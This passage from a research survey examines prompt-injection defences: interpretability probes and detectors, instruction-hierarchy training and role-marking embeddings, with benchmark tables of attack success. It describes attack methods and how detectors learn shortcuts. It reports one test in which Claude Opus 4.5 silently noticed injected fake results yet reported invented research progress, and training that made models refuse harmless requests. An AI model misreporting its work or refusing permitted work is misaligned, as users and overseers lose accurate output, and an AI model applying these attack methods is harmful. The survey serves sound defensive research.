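Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a more direct way to look for recognition. It is designed to find words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

The lens starts from the effect of a small change. If the residual stream *h* at some layer shifts slightly, the final-layer states of that token and later tokens shift too. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the relation. The researchers average this matrix over token positions and 1,000 varied prompts:

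*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

The method then multiplies an activation by *J* and passes the result through the model's last step, which turns a final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the general tendency to say a word.

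One of their cases involves an injection. During a safety test, an auditing program gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them in its reply and instead reported research progress that was also invented. Inside the false results, the lens listed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison", but the reply contained no sign of this suspicion.

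This is a single case, in which the researchers did not test whether removing those words would have changed the reply. The lens is also approximate. It covers only ideas that fit in one token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A word's absence from the lists is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognise something.

### Five signals on the same attacks

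Gupta and Tembey, who both work for the security vendor Operant AI, compared five signals in an October 2026 study, including the system score they measured with role probes. They tested the signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 clean documents for each model. Every prompt was a single user message with a labelled task, such as a summary, followed by labelled external content, so the task and the attack had the same role tag.

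They adapted each signal to this format:

- Attention Tracker uses one minus the focus score, averaged over 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.
- The role score is the average system score of the external text.
- The exposure probe follows the design of Dong and colleagues, with training on AgentDojo.
- PIShield, an earlier detector, is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
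- The Jacobian lens score comes from a classifier trained on the same distinction. It uses the ranks of attack-related words in the lens, including the six from the Claude case, and also reads the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it can't block a reply before it starts.

Language models judged whether each reply did what the attacker wanted, and counted 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. No signal was trained on these outcomes. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the clean documents.

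| Signal | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Qwen: all | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed | Gemma: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.615 | 0.683 |
| Role score | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.707 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.519 | 0.788 | 0.711 |
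| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.980 | 0.935 |

On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield score almost the same over all attacks, at 0.794 and 0.793, but Attention Tracker does better on attacks that succeed and PIShield on attacks that fail. On both models, the first three signals detect successful attacks better than failed ones, and the other two detect failed attacks better. The smallest gap between successful and failed attacks is 0.046, with a margin of 0.023, for the role score on Gemma.

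Gupta and Tembey attribute the split to what each signal measures. A blatant injection is easy to notice and easy to refuse, so a probe that detects it scores highest when the attack fails. A successful attack has to influence the reply, so the model attends to it more. The Jacobian lens result on Gemma fits this explanation, since attack-related words were hardly more prominent in successful attacks than in clean documents (0.519).

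The successful and failed attacks differed in other ways. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, each with an added passage presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These make up 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen (7%) and 234 of the 569 on Gemma (41%). On Gemma, a signal could score well on successful attacks partly by responding to that passage. The Qwen result for attention is harder to explain this way, though differences in source or attack type could still contribute.

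The high scores for attention are compatible with the poor ones on AgentDojo. Gupta and Tembey used newer models and short, clearly divided prompts, and the 0.949 score covers only successful attacks. Kawasaki and Lee did not separate attacks by outcome. Nobody has shown that attention tracks attack success this well in long agent runs.

### Detectors that learn the wrong cue

A probe can score well without detecting injections. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for Zenity, another security vendor, trained linear probes on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. Many of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could label their texts correctly just by recognizing which collection they came from.

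In the usual test, where examples from every collection appear in both training and test data, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one collection at a time for testing, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified the source collection from the model's activations 96.6% of the time. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify the collection did not close the gap.

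Length and position can mislead a probe in the same way. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, on recorded web tasks. They added injections to page text or tool output and trained a probe to distinguish attacked steps from clean ones. The probe reached an AUC of 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output. A classifier given only four numbers about the step and the prompt's length reached 1.000 on both.

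One of the four was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attacked one. A real detector would not have access to this difference, but the control still shows that a measure can score well on the test without reading the injection.

For injections in a banner on the screenshot, the probe scored 0.998. Li and colleagues then kept the banner's place and size but replaced its text with gibberish of the same length, a harmless command, or a blank box. If the probe responds to the malicious message, it should score the real banner higher than the gibberish. The confidence interval for that comparison included chance, so the probe did not reliably distinguish the two. With only 20 test runs, the result can't show that the probe ignores meaning altogether.

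The exposure probe passes some of these controls. Holding out the task suite, attack and system prompt together makes simple memorisation less likely, and the gap between training and test scores shrank as the training set grew. The Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks, while the hidden-state classifiers that Kawasaki and Lee trained on single collections averaged 0.58 on the other collections. Those classifiers had far smaller training sets, which may explain much of the difference.

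A harmless command in a clean document is the most relevant control for instruction status. In the five-signal comparison, the published examples of clean documents include a request to a web service and an extract from a labour law, neither of which contains an instruction to the assistant. A detector could separate such texts from attacks by detecting any instruction, but it would then also flag Priya's innocent request to the user.

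### Presence, recognition and influence

A probe that reliably detects injected instructions can be much worse at predicting whether the model will follow them. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained separate probes on attention patterns to detect an injection and to predict whether it would succeed. According to Gupta and Tembey, the detection probe separated injected prompts from clean ones perfectly in six models, with an AUROC of 1.000. Among the injected prompts, its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained on the outcomes.

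The evidence supports this division of the signals:

| Property | Closest signals | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction is present | PIShield, exposure probe | They may respond to any command, or to the source or length of the text |
| The model recognises it as an attack | Jacobian lens, written reasoning | Recognition may leave no readable word, and doesn't ensure a safe action |
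| It influences the reply | Attention Tracker, and less clearly the role score | The link is a correlation, and the useful heads change in agent runs |

The exposure probe is the hardest to classify as a detector of an injection's presence or of its success. Its training labels mark presence, but in the five-signal comparison it did better on successful attacks. It reads the state just before the reply, which may contain signs of both the injection and the coming action. On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that probes trained on exposure scored 0.959 to 0.976 on new data, while probes trained on eventual success scored 0.825 to 0.891. This is evidence that the state reflects presence more than success, although eventual success also depends on later turns, which the probe doesn't read.

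None of the three properties determines whether the model should follow the instruction. When the user delegates authority to Priya's email, her request is present and should influence the action, so a detector that raises an alarm whenever attention moves to the email would block legitimate work. *AlignSentinel* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a classifier that uses the full pattern of attention between an input and the higher-priority instruction. It distinguishes text with no instruction, text with a compatible instruction and text with a conflicting one, and it detects conflicts better than a version with only two classes.

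## Training experiments on the cues models use for roles

A detector can block an injection, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow one. Developers therefore also train models to prioritize instructions by source, and this has made the models much harder to attack. It is less clear that the training teaches them to use role tags. A model can get the same reward by relying on anything that correlates with the role in its training data, such as the wording of typical attacks or the text's position in the prompt.

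### Instruction-hierarchy training since 2024

The method goes back to OpenAI, where Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples for *The Instruction Hierarchy*. In the first kind, the instructions are compatible. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different roles and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second kind, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the model learns to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked one. For closed tasks such as summarising, the researchers treated all instructions in the user's text as material to process rather than commands to follow, and they treated everything a web search returned the same way.

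Training improved the model's resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt by 63%. Resistance to kinds of attack left out of training, such as injections through tools other than the browser, improved by up to 34%. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often when they looked like attacks.

OpenAI published several results from larger versions of this training in 2026. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning. A second model wrote the attacks, and a short program checked whether each reply satisfied the higher-ranked instruction. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers, who could adapt their attempts as they went, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after.

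OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model and a group of defending models that train against each other. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. The success rate of forged reasoning, which had reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1, fell below 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.99% of attacks in the company's hierarchy tests and 99.79% of its indirect injections. In a harder outside test by the security company Gray Swan, with 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

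Other researchers have worked with open models and longer rankings. Bolliger and Jäger trained for a hierarchy of five ranks, and *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) cites a benchmark with up to 12 ranks. The same paper describes VerIH, a dataset for training models to reason about which instruction should take priority. In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how VerIH training affected Qwen3-8B's handling of conflicts from IHEval. Compliance with the higher-ranked instruction rose from 27.7% to 47.6% in single-turn conversations and from 25.8% to 51.7% in longer ones.

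We can't tell from these scores which cue the models learned. Guo and colleagues put the conflicting instructions only in lower-ranked roles so that they could write the checking programs in advance. A model could therefore do well by rejecting anything that looks like an attack. To prevent this, they added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, average robustness was slightly higher (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but the score on harmless requests was much lower (83.1% instead of 95.0%). The added requests penalize blanket refusal, but they don't force the model to use the tags.

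The model may have learned mainly to discount user messages rather than to follow the full ranking. Its scores rose by 11 to 12 points in conflicts where the user's text had the lower rank, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer text.

### Moving an override into the system text

A direct test is to move the attack to a higher-ranked role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data that followed Wallace and colleagues' recipe. In each test, the system text set up an adviser, for instance on finance, and gave the exact words for refusing certain requests. The user then made such a request, and the researchers added a sentence that lifted the restriction, either to the user's message or to the end of the system text. A model that uses roles should refuse when the sentence is in the user's message and be more willing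 to help when it is in the system text, which has the authority to change its own rules.

| Model | Refusals, override in user text | Refusals, override in system text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before this training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after this training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The training almost eliminated a 26-point difference in how often the model complied with an override in the user text and one in the system text. In 500 replies for each position (ten for each of 50 test cases), the trained model complied about once when the override was in the user text and four times when it was in the system text.

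Wang and colleagues think this result shows that the model responds to the pattern of an attack wherever it appears. Another explanation is that it learned to refuse whenever the system text contains a refusal rule. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it has no case in which helping is clearly right, since even the system override leaves a prompt that contradicts itself. Under either explanation, the trained model's behaviour depends less on the role than the original model's did. Wang and colleagues trained this model themselves, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI's trained models would behave.

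### Harmless training and hostile tests

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples, which were built from 50 system instructions and contained no attacks. Each user text could be read either as material to process or as a request. In one example, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical", and a model that discusses immortality has treated the material as an instruction.

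The tests, by contrast, are attacks. The system text instructs the model to guard a password, and the user's text, taken from public hacking games, tries to make it grant access or reveal its instructions. The training included no attacks to memorise, so any improvement must come from what the model learned on ordinary text. Llama may have been exposed to similar attacks in its earlier training, but before the fine-tuning it resisted at most 10% of the test attacks.

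The researchers also left out conversations in which the user may give instructions. A failure there could mean that the model misread the role or that it missed a conflict between instructions. In their set-up, system text is always an instruction and user text is always material to process, so a model that obeys the user has failed to distinguish the two.

### Telling roles apart by the kind of task

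The fine-tuned model resisted far more attacks, but some of its failures were odd. In one, the user's text included a request to check the grammar of the phrase that grants access, and the model did so and printed the phrase. In the training set, similar tasks had always appeared in the system text, so the model might have learned to obey certain kinds of task rather than text in a certain role.

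To find out, the researchers swapped the contents of the two roles. In the example above, the swap would put the question about living forever in the system text and the request to classify it in the user's message. A model that relies on roles should then respond to the question and ignore the request. The replies hardly changed, so the model was using the type of task to select which instruction to follow.

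The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, with answers that ignored the user's text. The table shows the share of attacks the model resisted.

| Fine-tuning | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Original data | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| With swapped data | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

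The swapped examples contain no attacks either, but training on them nearly tripled resistance to extraction. A single benchmark can be misleading. The model trained on the original data learned the task-type shortcut, yet on Gandalf Summarization alone it looks almost as good as its successor.

### Closeness to the start of the text

Swapping the contents breaks the link between role and task, but the text to obey still comes right after the opening tokens. Real system prompts often start with general remarks about the assistant. When Wang and colleagues put such remarks before the main instruction, the retrained model became much more vulnerable. The same remarks placed after the main instruction did much less harm.

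To measure the effect precisely, the researchers used a simpler attack. The model's task, set in the system text, is to say whether the user's text contains a certain password, so its reply should begin with "Yes" or "No". The user's text is designed to make the model begin with some other word. They could then compare the model's scores for the three words without judging a whole reply.

With nothing inserted, the model gave a proper answer every time. The first general remarks inserted cut this rate to below 50%, and further sentences lowered it gradually. But a remark adds meaning as well as distance, and the model might have treated the remark as its main task. So the researchers also tried inserting line breaks, which add distance but almost no meaning. In another test, they kept the words the same and moved only the position IDs of the main instruction away from the opening tokens.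 Both changes gradually weakened the instruction as the distance grew.

The last test is the strongest evidence for a position cue because the text is identical throughout. By contrast, Feng and Steinhardt found that moving the position IDs of two names hardly changed which country the model linked to each. A link between two items can remain after such a move even if an instruction loses its authority.

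Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gives special weight to whatever comes first and treats everything after it about equally. If a general remark comes first, the real instruction gets about the same weight as the user's text. The steep initial drop suggests that the meaning of the remarks also mattered, since distance alone had a more gradual effect.

The researchers guess that this shortcut is so easy to learn because pretrained models already attend strongly to the first tokens of a text (the "attention sink"), while role tags are rare in the text that models see before chat training. Making the tags trainable helped only a little. Adding training examples with remarks before the main instruction reduced the problem, but the researchers expect to need such repairs indefinitely, because each new dataset would leave some other shortcut open.

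### A gap in the position IDs

They instead make the roles differ more in the input by leaving a gap of size *d* in the position IDs between system and user text. If the last system token has ID *k*, the first user token gets *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1. Within each role, the IDs still rise by one with each token.

Suppose the system text takes up positions 0 to 8 and the gap is 256:

| Token | Ordinary ID | ID with the gap |
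|---|---|---|
| Last system token | 8 | 8 |
| First user token | 9 | 265 |
| Second user token | 10 | 266 |

The distance between the last system token and the first user token grows from 1 to 257, while adjacent user tokens remain 1 apart. Attention in these models depends on the distance between tokens, so the gap affects every comparison between a user token and a system token, indicating that they belong to different sections. The words stay the same, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the gap means.

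The researchers tried five gap sizes and chose the one with the lowest validation loss for each model, which was 512 for Llama-3-8B and 256 for Gemma-2-9B. The table compares fine-tuning with the gap to ordinary fine-tuning, where both use the original data without swapped examples.

| Attack collection | Llama, ordinary | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
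| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helps most where ordinary fine-tuning does badly, although Llama got slightly worse on the first collection. But it counters the task-type shortcut less effectively than swapped examples do. Swapped examples alone raised Llama to 96% on extraction and 72% on hijacking, compared with 62% and 37% for the gap alone.

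The results are better for the start-of-text shortcut. With the swapped examples included, the researchers again inserted remarks before the main instruction. Models with a gap of 256 or 512 resisted more attacks than those with ordinary fine-tuning, trainable tags or extra training examples with inserted remarks. This held for Llama and Gemma on all four collections.

The measured side effects of the gap were small. On harmless password checks, Llama was right 98% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with a gap of 512. Gemma scored 100% in every version. Fine-tuning with the gap also moved the models no further from their original behaviour than ordinary fine-tuning did.

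Wang and colleagues also judged the quality of general replies by the probability the original model assigned them. By this measure, the gap did not harm Llama, whose score rose from −14.44 to −13.97 or −13.05 (higher is better). But the original Gemma's own replies scored −82.74, far below the −35 to −37 of the versions fine-tuned with and without the gap. This is most likely because it wrote longer replies, and every extra word lowers the total. The measure is therefore a poor guide to quality, and the claim that the method does not harm replies rests on narrow tests.

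It is also unclear whether the gap teaches the model to identify roles. With short prompts and a gap of 512, all system tokens are close to the start and all user tokens are more than 512 positions away. Distance from the start, the cue that caused the original problem, then separates the roles almost perfectly, so a model could do well by continuing to use it. System text much longer than the gap would be a good test, because its later parts would fall at distances where the model had seen only user text in training. The experiments also cover only two roles in a single turn, and an agent that alternates between user messages and tool results would need many gaps. Other designs, such as rotating the embeddings of data tokens, mark each token without using distance.

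### System text at the end of the prompt

In most conversations, the user's message comes after the system text, so it is further from the start and closer to the reply. Some researchers attribute failures of the instruction hierarchy to models favouring recent text. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by moving the system text.

They first needed a measure of each role's influence. They removed all the text in one role and compared the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply before and after:

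*I*(*R*) = JSD( *P*(with all text), *P*(without role *R*) )

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when they don't overlap. Suppose the system text requires capitals, the user wants lower case, and the model starts in lower case with probability 0.9. If removing the user's message lowers this probability to 0.1, the user's influence, measured by JSD, is 0.37. If removing the system text raises it only to 0.95, the system's influence is 0.005. The user's message therefore has far more influence than the system text, even though it ranks lower.

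Liu and colleagues found this inversion often, especially in long conversations with conflicts. They then moved the system text to the end of the prompt, just before the reply. In the cases where the model broke the hierarchy, the lower-ranked roles still had more influence, so the most recent text does not always have the most influence. The difference still grew with longer conversations and open conflicts.

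The researchers conclude that the measure tracks role rather than position. This conclusion is too strong, partly because of the cases they examined. When a model breaks the hierarchy, it has usually done what the user asked, so we would expect the user's text to have a large influence wherever the system text appears. The measure also covers only the first token, and the researchers call it a proxy that can't establish a cause.

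The control also doesn't test the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, a preference for early text. Moving the system text to the end leaves the user's text nearer the start, so a model with that preference should give the user more influence, which is consistent with the result. The experiment therefore counts only against a simple preference for recent text. In ordinary prompts, however, the system text came first and the user's text still often had more influence, so an early position can't be enough by itself either.

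Content also matters. Compliance improved when Liu and colleagues put a neutral sentence in place of the assistant's earlier replies, which had often used the forbidden format the user requested. It improved even more when they used full replies that ignored the conflicting request. Shorter text can't explain that second gain. The model seems to continue the pattern of its earlier replies.

Their remedy, IHDec, adjusts the model's output probabilities during generation. When a lower-ranked role has more influence than a higher-ranked one, IHDec shifts the probabilities towards those the model would produce without the lower-ranked text. In IHEval tests with conflicting instructions, this raised Llama's compliance from 15.1% to 52.1% in single turns and from 31.2% to 50.7% in longer conversations. Generation took about twice as long in most tests with Qwen3 models. Like the method of Zeng,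 Lee and colleagues, IHDec needs the role boundaries, so a better score doesn't mean that the model itself detects them.

### Attention after reinforcement learning

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, looked for a change inside the model after training. Their method rewards a model for helping the user, but only within a limit. Average compliance with the system text, which a judge model scores from 0 to 1, has to reach a threshold *τ*, here 0.7. A weight *λ* sets how much compliance counts, and the training adjusts it as it goes:

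new *λ* = max( 0, *λ* − *η* · (average compliance − *τ*) )

If average compliance is 0.6 and the step size *η* is 0.5, *λ* rises by 0.05, and the next update puts more weight on the system text. Once compliance exceeds 0.7, *λ* falls. On conflicting instructions, this method raised Qwen3-1.7B's compliance from 0.56 to 0.70 and its helpfulness to the user from 0.26 to 0.47. Training on compliance alone gave a compliance of 0.75 and a helpfulness of 0.22, so the limit prevents much of the loss in helpfulness.

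Chen and colleagues then used 200 prompts to compare attention at the last prompt token before and after training. In the heads that attend furthest back, the share of attention to the system text rose from 82.2% to 82.7%, and the share to the user's text fell from 9.9% to 9.5%. They describe the shift as systematic but say it doesn't prove a cause.

The shift is very small compared with the change in behaviour. The untrained model already gave more than 80% of this attention to the system text and still complied poorly, so too little attention can't have been the cause. The measure also can't separate role from position. The system text always came first, so more attention to it would look the same as more attention to distant text, and the researchers found both.

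### A cue that training can change

The evidence suggests that models use position as a cue for roles, and that this cue depends on training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model relied on the type of task until training on swapped examples made that cue useless. It then relied on closeness to the start, and training on examples with remarks before the instruction weakened that cue too. A fixed property of the network would not change with the training data in this way. Ye and colleagues found that the system score in gpt-oss-20b falls at later positions, which suggests that released models have a similar cue, but their training data also nearly always puts system text first.

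Part of the cue may still come from pretraining. If the attention sink makes the first tokens easy for pretrained models to recognise, position will be the shortcut they learn most readily whenever the data allow it. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this in the original Llama-3-8B because it already failed so many attacks that inserting text could hardly make its results worse.

To test whether the preference for early text comes from the training data, an experimenter could train one copy of a model with system text always at the start and another with correctly tagged system text at the start, in the middle and at the end equally often. If the second copy followed system text equally well in all three places, the preference would come from the data. If it still favoured the start, the preference would come from something other than the data. The inserted remarks don't test this, because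 they move the main instruction further back but never put the user's text before it.

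## Experiments that mark the role on every token

Training can change how a model uses role tags, but the tags remain at the edges of each turn. If Priya's "Send" comes 1,500 tokens into an email, attention has to carry the role to it from a distant tag, and may more easily pick up a cue from the surrounding words.

Some researchers therefore change every token's vector according to its role. The software that assembles the prompt has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can apply the mark before the first layer. An attacker controls only the words of the email and can't add or remove the mark by typing. The gap in position IDs also separates roles in the input, but through distance, leaving each token's vector unchanged.

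### A learned vector for each role

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, took the idea from BERT, an older language model that adds a vector to each token to show which of two text segments it belongs to. They give each token a role number *r*ₘ (0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output) and add a learned vector for that role:

*e*ₘ = *E*[*x*ₘ] + *S*[*r*ₘ]

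*E*[*x*ₘ] is the ordinary embedding of the token at position *m*, and *S* is a small table with one row per role. If the embedding of "Send" were (3, 1) and the row for the data role were (0.5, −0.5), the word would enter the network as (3.5, 0.5) wherever it appeared in an email. *S* has no meaning at first, and the model learns it during instruction training along with its other weights.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions without any attacks, then tested it with 17 kinds of injection. The table shows the average share of attacks it resisted.

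| How the prompt separates its parts | No role vectors | Role vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text labels | 24.8% | 24.5% |
| Special tokens | 24.8% | 51.0% |

The role vectors had no effect with plain labels but doubled resistance with special tokens. This is surprising, since a mark on every token should make the tags at the edges less important. Wu and colleagues recommend using role vectors and special tokens together.

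Another test changed only the mark, giving the data tokens in Llama-3-8B the user-role vector and leaving the words and tags alone. The table shows how often the model resisted a simple injection after training on three datasets.

| Training data | No role vectors | Correct vectors | Data marked as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chats | 64.4% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| Chats with system instructions | 61.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% |
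| Chats with attacks | 83.7% | 87.0% | 76.9% |

The wrong mark lowered scores by 6 to 10 points, so the models do use the vectors. But in the first two rows, a model with the wrong mark still resisted far more attacks than one trained without role vectors, so much of the gain there doesn't depend on marking the data correctly. One possible reason is that some training examples didn't separate data from user text, so training did little to make the model treat the two vectors differently.

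With four roles, the method can also separate system text from user text. When the attack was in the user's message, the average resistance of the model trained on general chats rose from 47.3% to 69.9%. Jailbreaks optimised to get around safety training succeeded almost every time, with or without role vectors. Wu and colleagues had not expected to stop these, since their training data contained no such attacks. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) builds on the design by adding a second learned vector for each role.

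### Role vectors against long fake conversations

Experiments with Llama 3 tried role vectors on another attack, in which the user's turn contains a long invented conversation where an assistant misbehaves again and again. The more examples it contains, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern. If *p* is the probability of the bad reply and *n* the number of examples, the relation is roughly

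−log *p* = *C* / *n*ᵃ

Ordinary fine-tuning against such attacks mostly raises *C*, which an attacker can overcome with more examples. If *a* is 0.5, doubling *C* means the attacker needs four times as many. Lowering *a* helps much more. Cutting −log *p* to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples when *a* is 0.5, but 10,000 times as many when *a* is 0.25.

The experimenters marked the user's and the assistant's tokens with fixed vectors instead of learned ones:

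*h*′ = *h* + *γ* |*h*| *r*

Here *r* is the model's own embedding of the word "user" or "assistant", scaled to length 1, and |*h*| is the length of the token's vector, so a longer vector gets a larger mark. One version added the mark only to the embeddings (*γ* = 0.8). Another added it at every layer but the last (*γ* = 0.5) and also removed the component of *h* along the other role's vector.

After fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples, both versions lowered *a* more than the same fine-tuning without marks, and marking every layer worked better. But when the prompt contained a harmless number sequence, the model with marks at every layer also learned less from the earlier numbers. The marks may have weakened its general ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt, as well as its tendency to copy a fake assistant.

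### Rotating the data

In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues replaced the learned vector with a fixed rotation. Instruction tokens keep their ordinary embedding *E*[*x*], and data tokens get *R* *E*[*x*]. The rotation *R* splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by an angle θ:

(*a*, *b*) → (*a* cos θ − *b* sin θ, *a* sin θ + *b* cos θ)

At 90 degrees, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the formula reduces to (*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The length is still √10, and the two vectors are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation also preserves the angles between data tokens, so similar embeddings remain similar. It adds no parameters, and the model can't shrink it during training as it could a learned vector.

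A rotated pair could match another token's ordinary embedding. If some other word had the embedding (−1, 3), the network couldn't distinguish that word in an instruction from the rotated word in the data. Such a match is unlikely because real embeddings have thousands of dimensions and occupy only part of the space.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned each of six pretrained models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, in three ways: with tags alone, with an added learned vector for data (the offset), and with the rotation. The training set had about 52,000 ordinary tasks and no attacks. The table gives the SEP scores of four models.

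| Model | Tags only | Learned offset | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

The rotation raised the score of all six models by 12.3 to 44.1 points over tags alone. Mistral 7B gained the most, but its gain is less impressive because the rotated model carried out only 25.3% of the stray instructions even when they stood among its real instructions, down from 45.0%. In Qwen3 8B, that share rose from 58.9% to 66.3%, so its gain is more convincing. Of the eight angles Zverev and colleagues tried on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees gave the highest score.

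They then tested the models on injections from the BIPIA benchmark and on the StruQ attacks. BIPIA hides instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. The StruQ attacks are meant to make the model print a particular word. The injection is either at the end of the data (in-distribution) or at both the beginning and the end (out-of-distribution). The table shows the average attack success rates for the six models.

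| Test | Tags only | Learned offset | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The offset made little difference, and on the last test it did worse than tags alone. The rotation did better on every test, but the improvement varied widely between models. On out-of-distribution StruQ attacks, nearly all of the average improvement came from Qwen3 8B (45.3% to 7.6%) and Mistral 7B (24.3% to 10.8%). The average rate for the other four models barely changed (50.2% to 49.4%).

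Zverev and colleagues' poor results for the offset conflict with those of Wu and colleagues. Both groups fine-tuned Llama 2 13B with special tokens on versions of the same instruction dataset, then tested it on in-distribution StruQ attacks. The offset raised average resistance from 50.6% to 66.4% in Wu and colleagues' tests, but only from 54.7% to 55.8% in those of Zverev and colleagues. The groups used different training answers and settings, among other differences, so the benefit of an offset seems to depend heavily on such details.

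### How long the distinction survives

A mark at the input helps only if later layers can still use it. Zverev and colleagues trained probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. They put an instruction in the data of half the prompts, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising words that sound like commands.

With tags alone, a probe could separate the two reliably only after several layers. With the offset or the rotation, a probe separated them perfectly at the input because the researchers had introduced the difference there. In later layers, accuracy for the offset fell to about the level of tags alone, while the rotated model kept the highest accuracy throughout.

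The model could have undone the rotation in its early layers and then processed the data as usual. To check, the researchers compared the last prompt token's state in the rotated model with its state in the tags-only model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rose from near 0 to about 0.8 at layer 8, then fell to about 0.7. For the model with the offset, the similarity passed 0.9 at layer 9. The rotated model therefore didn't simply return to ordinary processing, but it is harder to say how much of the remaining difference comes from the rotation, since two separately fine-tuned models would differ somewhat anyway.

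The researchers also looked for a direction in the activations that distinguishes instructions from other text. With tags alone, 39% of the tokens in stray instructions registered as instructions along this direction, compared with 15% after the rotation. Because the direction was found by contrasting tasks with the material for them, it is closer to a measure of whether text is an instruction than of what role it has.

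The best evidence that the model relies on the rotation comes from removing it. When the researchers restored the ordinary embeddings only for the tokens of a stray instruction in the data, keeping all the words and tags the same, the model carried out the instruction almost twice as often.

### Adding the mark again at every layer

If a mark fades on its way through the network, software can keep adding it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give every layer its own table of learned role vectors:

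*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *S*ⱼ[*k*ᵢ]

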